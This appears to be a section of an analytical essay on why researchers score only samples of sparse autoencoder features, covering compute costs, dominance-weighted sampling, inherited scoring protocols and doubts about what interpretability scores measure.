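*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* is the best test of whether cost limits how many features researchers score, because its collection of SAEs is very large and its computing budget is known. Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang of Purdue University evaluated 618 SAEs: the 252 from SAEBench, 96 for GPT-2 small, 108 more for Gemma 2 2B, and 162 that they trained themselves. The 456 existing SAEs have 18.2 million features. Zhang and Wang sampled a little over 28,000 features from all 618 SAEs, or about 45 per SAE.

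The 150 to 200 GPU-hours for the whole evaluation equal 19 to 26 seconds of GPU time per sampled feature, or 1.1 to 1.4 cents at $2 per GPU-hour. These are upper limits on the time and cost of labelling and scoring, because the total includes other measurements.

At the same rate, the 18.2 million features would take about 97,000 to 130,000 GPU-hours and cost between $195,000 and $260,000. The job would take about three years on the workstation's four GPUs. No university group would do this to compare SAE designs, so cost is enough to explain scoring only a sample here.

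But cost doesn't determine which features go into the sample. The usual practice is to draw them at random and give them equal weight, and Zhang and Wang object to this because some features do much more of the work than others. They define a feature's dominance on a token $x$ as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features account for 7.8% of the total activation on a token, although the dictionaries have thousands of features. A random sample of 1,000 features from a dictionary of 16,384 would on average include fewer than one of those ten.

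Zhang and Wang therefore sorted features into four groups by average dominance and sampled from each. Their scorer correctly predicted the order of activation strength for 61.8% of questions about the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of questions about the rest. The gap was small on average, but 65% of SAEs showed it. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK SAEs and 5.1 for TopK SAEs. Gated SAEs showed no significant gap, and neither did JumpReLU SAEs, the design Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope.

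The researchers suspect that their JumpReLU SAEs had too many active features for the gap to show, because they didn't tune the sparsity settings for each model. In separate tests on public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and three Qwen3 models, they again found lower scores for the dominant features. The evidence on Gemma Scope is therefore mixed, but the test suggests that a publisher who can't score a whole dictionary could begin cheaply with the features that readers will meet most often. Detection with Llama 70B costs about $24 for the most dominant quarter of 16,384 features, using 100 contexts per feature.

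### What surveys of practice show

Van der Ben and colleagues review how researchers evaluate SAEs in an appendix to their study of repeatability. They describe label scoring as the predominant way to assess interpretability, alongside measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and sparsity. The review covers choices that affect scores, including the number of contexts and the size of the scorer, but does not relate them to cost. It also does not count how many papers use each kind of score.

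Their own experiments are better evidence of how much computing is needed. To save computing, they scored each feature on few contexts and trained one Apertus dictionary that was smaller than the others. They limited the test to five draws and three paraphrases to balance statistical precision against computing.

Yet the scorer probably cost little. The earlier estimate for the whole study was about $30 at Llama 70B prices, and time may have been a tighter limit than money. The study lists about 24 hours for Pythia and 27.4 for Apertus, although the hours for the individual Apertus experiments add up to only 22.8. In nearly every row, the hours equal the number of calls divided by 1,000, so the times look like estimates at one call every 3.6 seconds, with no parallel calls.

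At that pace, one labelling call and one detection call for each of 16,384 features would take 33 hours. Making twenty calls at a time would cut this to under two hours, if the provider allows it, but somebody has to write and monitor the software. A researcher who needs an answer this week may score only 250 features for that reason alone, even when scoring all of them would cost little.

### Copied protocols

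Scoring methods spread more effectively through software than through papers, and their faults spread with them. Neuronpedia's server runs a modified copy of sae-auto-interp, the predecessor of EleutherAI's delphi library. The project's dependency list does not pin a version, so Chen had to infer which version produced the stored runs.

Chen found that the "center examples" option in current versions of delphi is inverted, so turning it on produces contexts that are not centred. Two groups could both report using delphi with centred examples but have scored different kinds of context.

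Later projects also inherited their choice of contexts. OpenAI mixed the strongest contexts with random ones for simulation in 2023. Later projects kept the mixture for methods in which more random text would cost far less, so a protocol that began as a response to the price of GPT-4 can stay in use after that price is no longer a constraint. Van der Ben and colleagues call their ten strongest contexts per feature the standard choice.

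Researchers also have a good reason to follow earlier work. They want to compare a new SAE with published results, and a better test would make the older numbers useless for that. But the comparison only works if they also use the same corpus, scorer and way of cutting contexts. Van der Ben and colleagues showed how much the average can change when these differ.

### Doubts about what a score means

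Some researchers may leave scores out because they don't trust them. This would be a stronger reason than cost, since it would remain even if scoring were free. Chen cites a 2026 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which studies SAEs trained on models with random weights. Such models have learned nothing about language, yet their features score well on the usual measures.

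Zhang and Wang object to the form of the test. Suppose a feature is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens, and its label is "Socrates". A random sample of text is unlikely to include either, so a scorer that always answers no gets everything right, and the test misses the error in the label. EleutherAI's detection test avoids this extreme case by including activating contexts, which make up half of the total in its main experiments. A milder form of the problem remains, because if only 2% of the activations came from Los Angeles, 50 randomly chosen activating contexts would have a 36% chance of including none of them.

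They also criticise scoring methods in which the scorer rates activation strength on a fixed scale of ten or so levels. One unusually strong activation stretches the scale, so most of the others end up in the same low level. In their alternative, the scorer sees three contexts, one each from the lowest, middle and highest part of the feature's range, and uses only the label to order them by activation strength. Random guessing gets the exact order right one time in six.

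To check the idea, they made 80 artificial features and gave each a correct label and one that swapped the middle and strong activations. Ranking gave the correct label the higher score for all 80 features, scoring on a fixed scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring for at most 22. Detection and fuzzing are only meant to test where a feature is active, and both labels agree on that, so the result is less damaging to those methods than it looks. A reader who wants to know whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right name for a feature may not care which mentions of the bridge activate it most.

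A label can also correctly describe the text that activates a feature and still mislead readers about what the feature does. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that is active on "the" and another that is active on possessives such as "whose". Over the test text, the features were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. When the researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activations, both raised the score of the same next token, "aim", on most prompts. The two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.943. Both labels would probably score well on detection, and a reader would not learn from them that the features have nearly the same effect.

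A feature's label also depends on the text used to produce it. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled one Pythia feature on four corpora. The label described products, services and technical processes on the Pile (simulation score 0.813), disclosures and directives on Wikipedia (0.444), and comments in assembly language on computer code (0.743). A site that stores one label per feature, with a score from the same corpus, would show only one of these descriptions and give no sign of the others.

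The test on GPT-2 XL that found high error rates in confident labels dates from 2023, so doubts it raised could help explain why dictionaries released in 2024 lacked scores. The studies by Chen, Zhang and Wang, and van der Ben's group all came out in 2026, too late to be a reason, though they may discourage anyone from adding scores now.

### Demand for the scores

Interest in the dictionaries themselves also changed. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites several studies in which SAE features did worse than supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples of a concept. In one of them, a 2025 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. Most of the update's authors had also worked on Gemma Scope. A team moving to other work has little reason to score 30 million existing labels, whatever the price.

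Many uses of labels don't require a score in advance. Someone searching Neuronpedia for features about deception can check a few dozen candidates in minutes by reading the contexts below each label. Scores matter more when software picks features by their labels and no person reads the contexts. In that case the researcher can score the selected features on the text they intend to study, instead of relying on an old scoring run from another corpus. Detection scoring on 200 contexts for each of 100 features costs a little over a dollar with Llama 70B.
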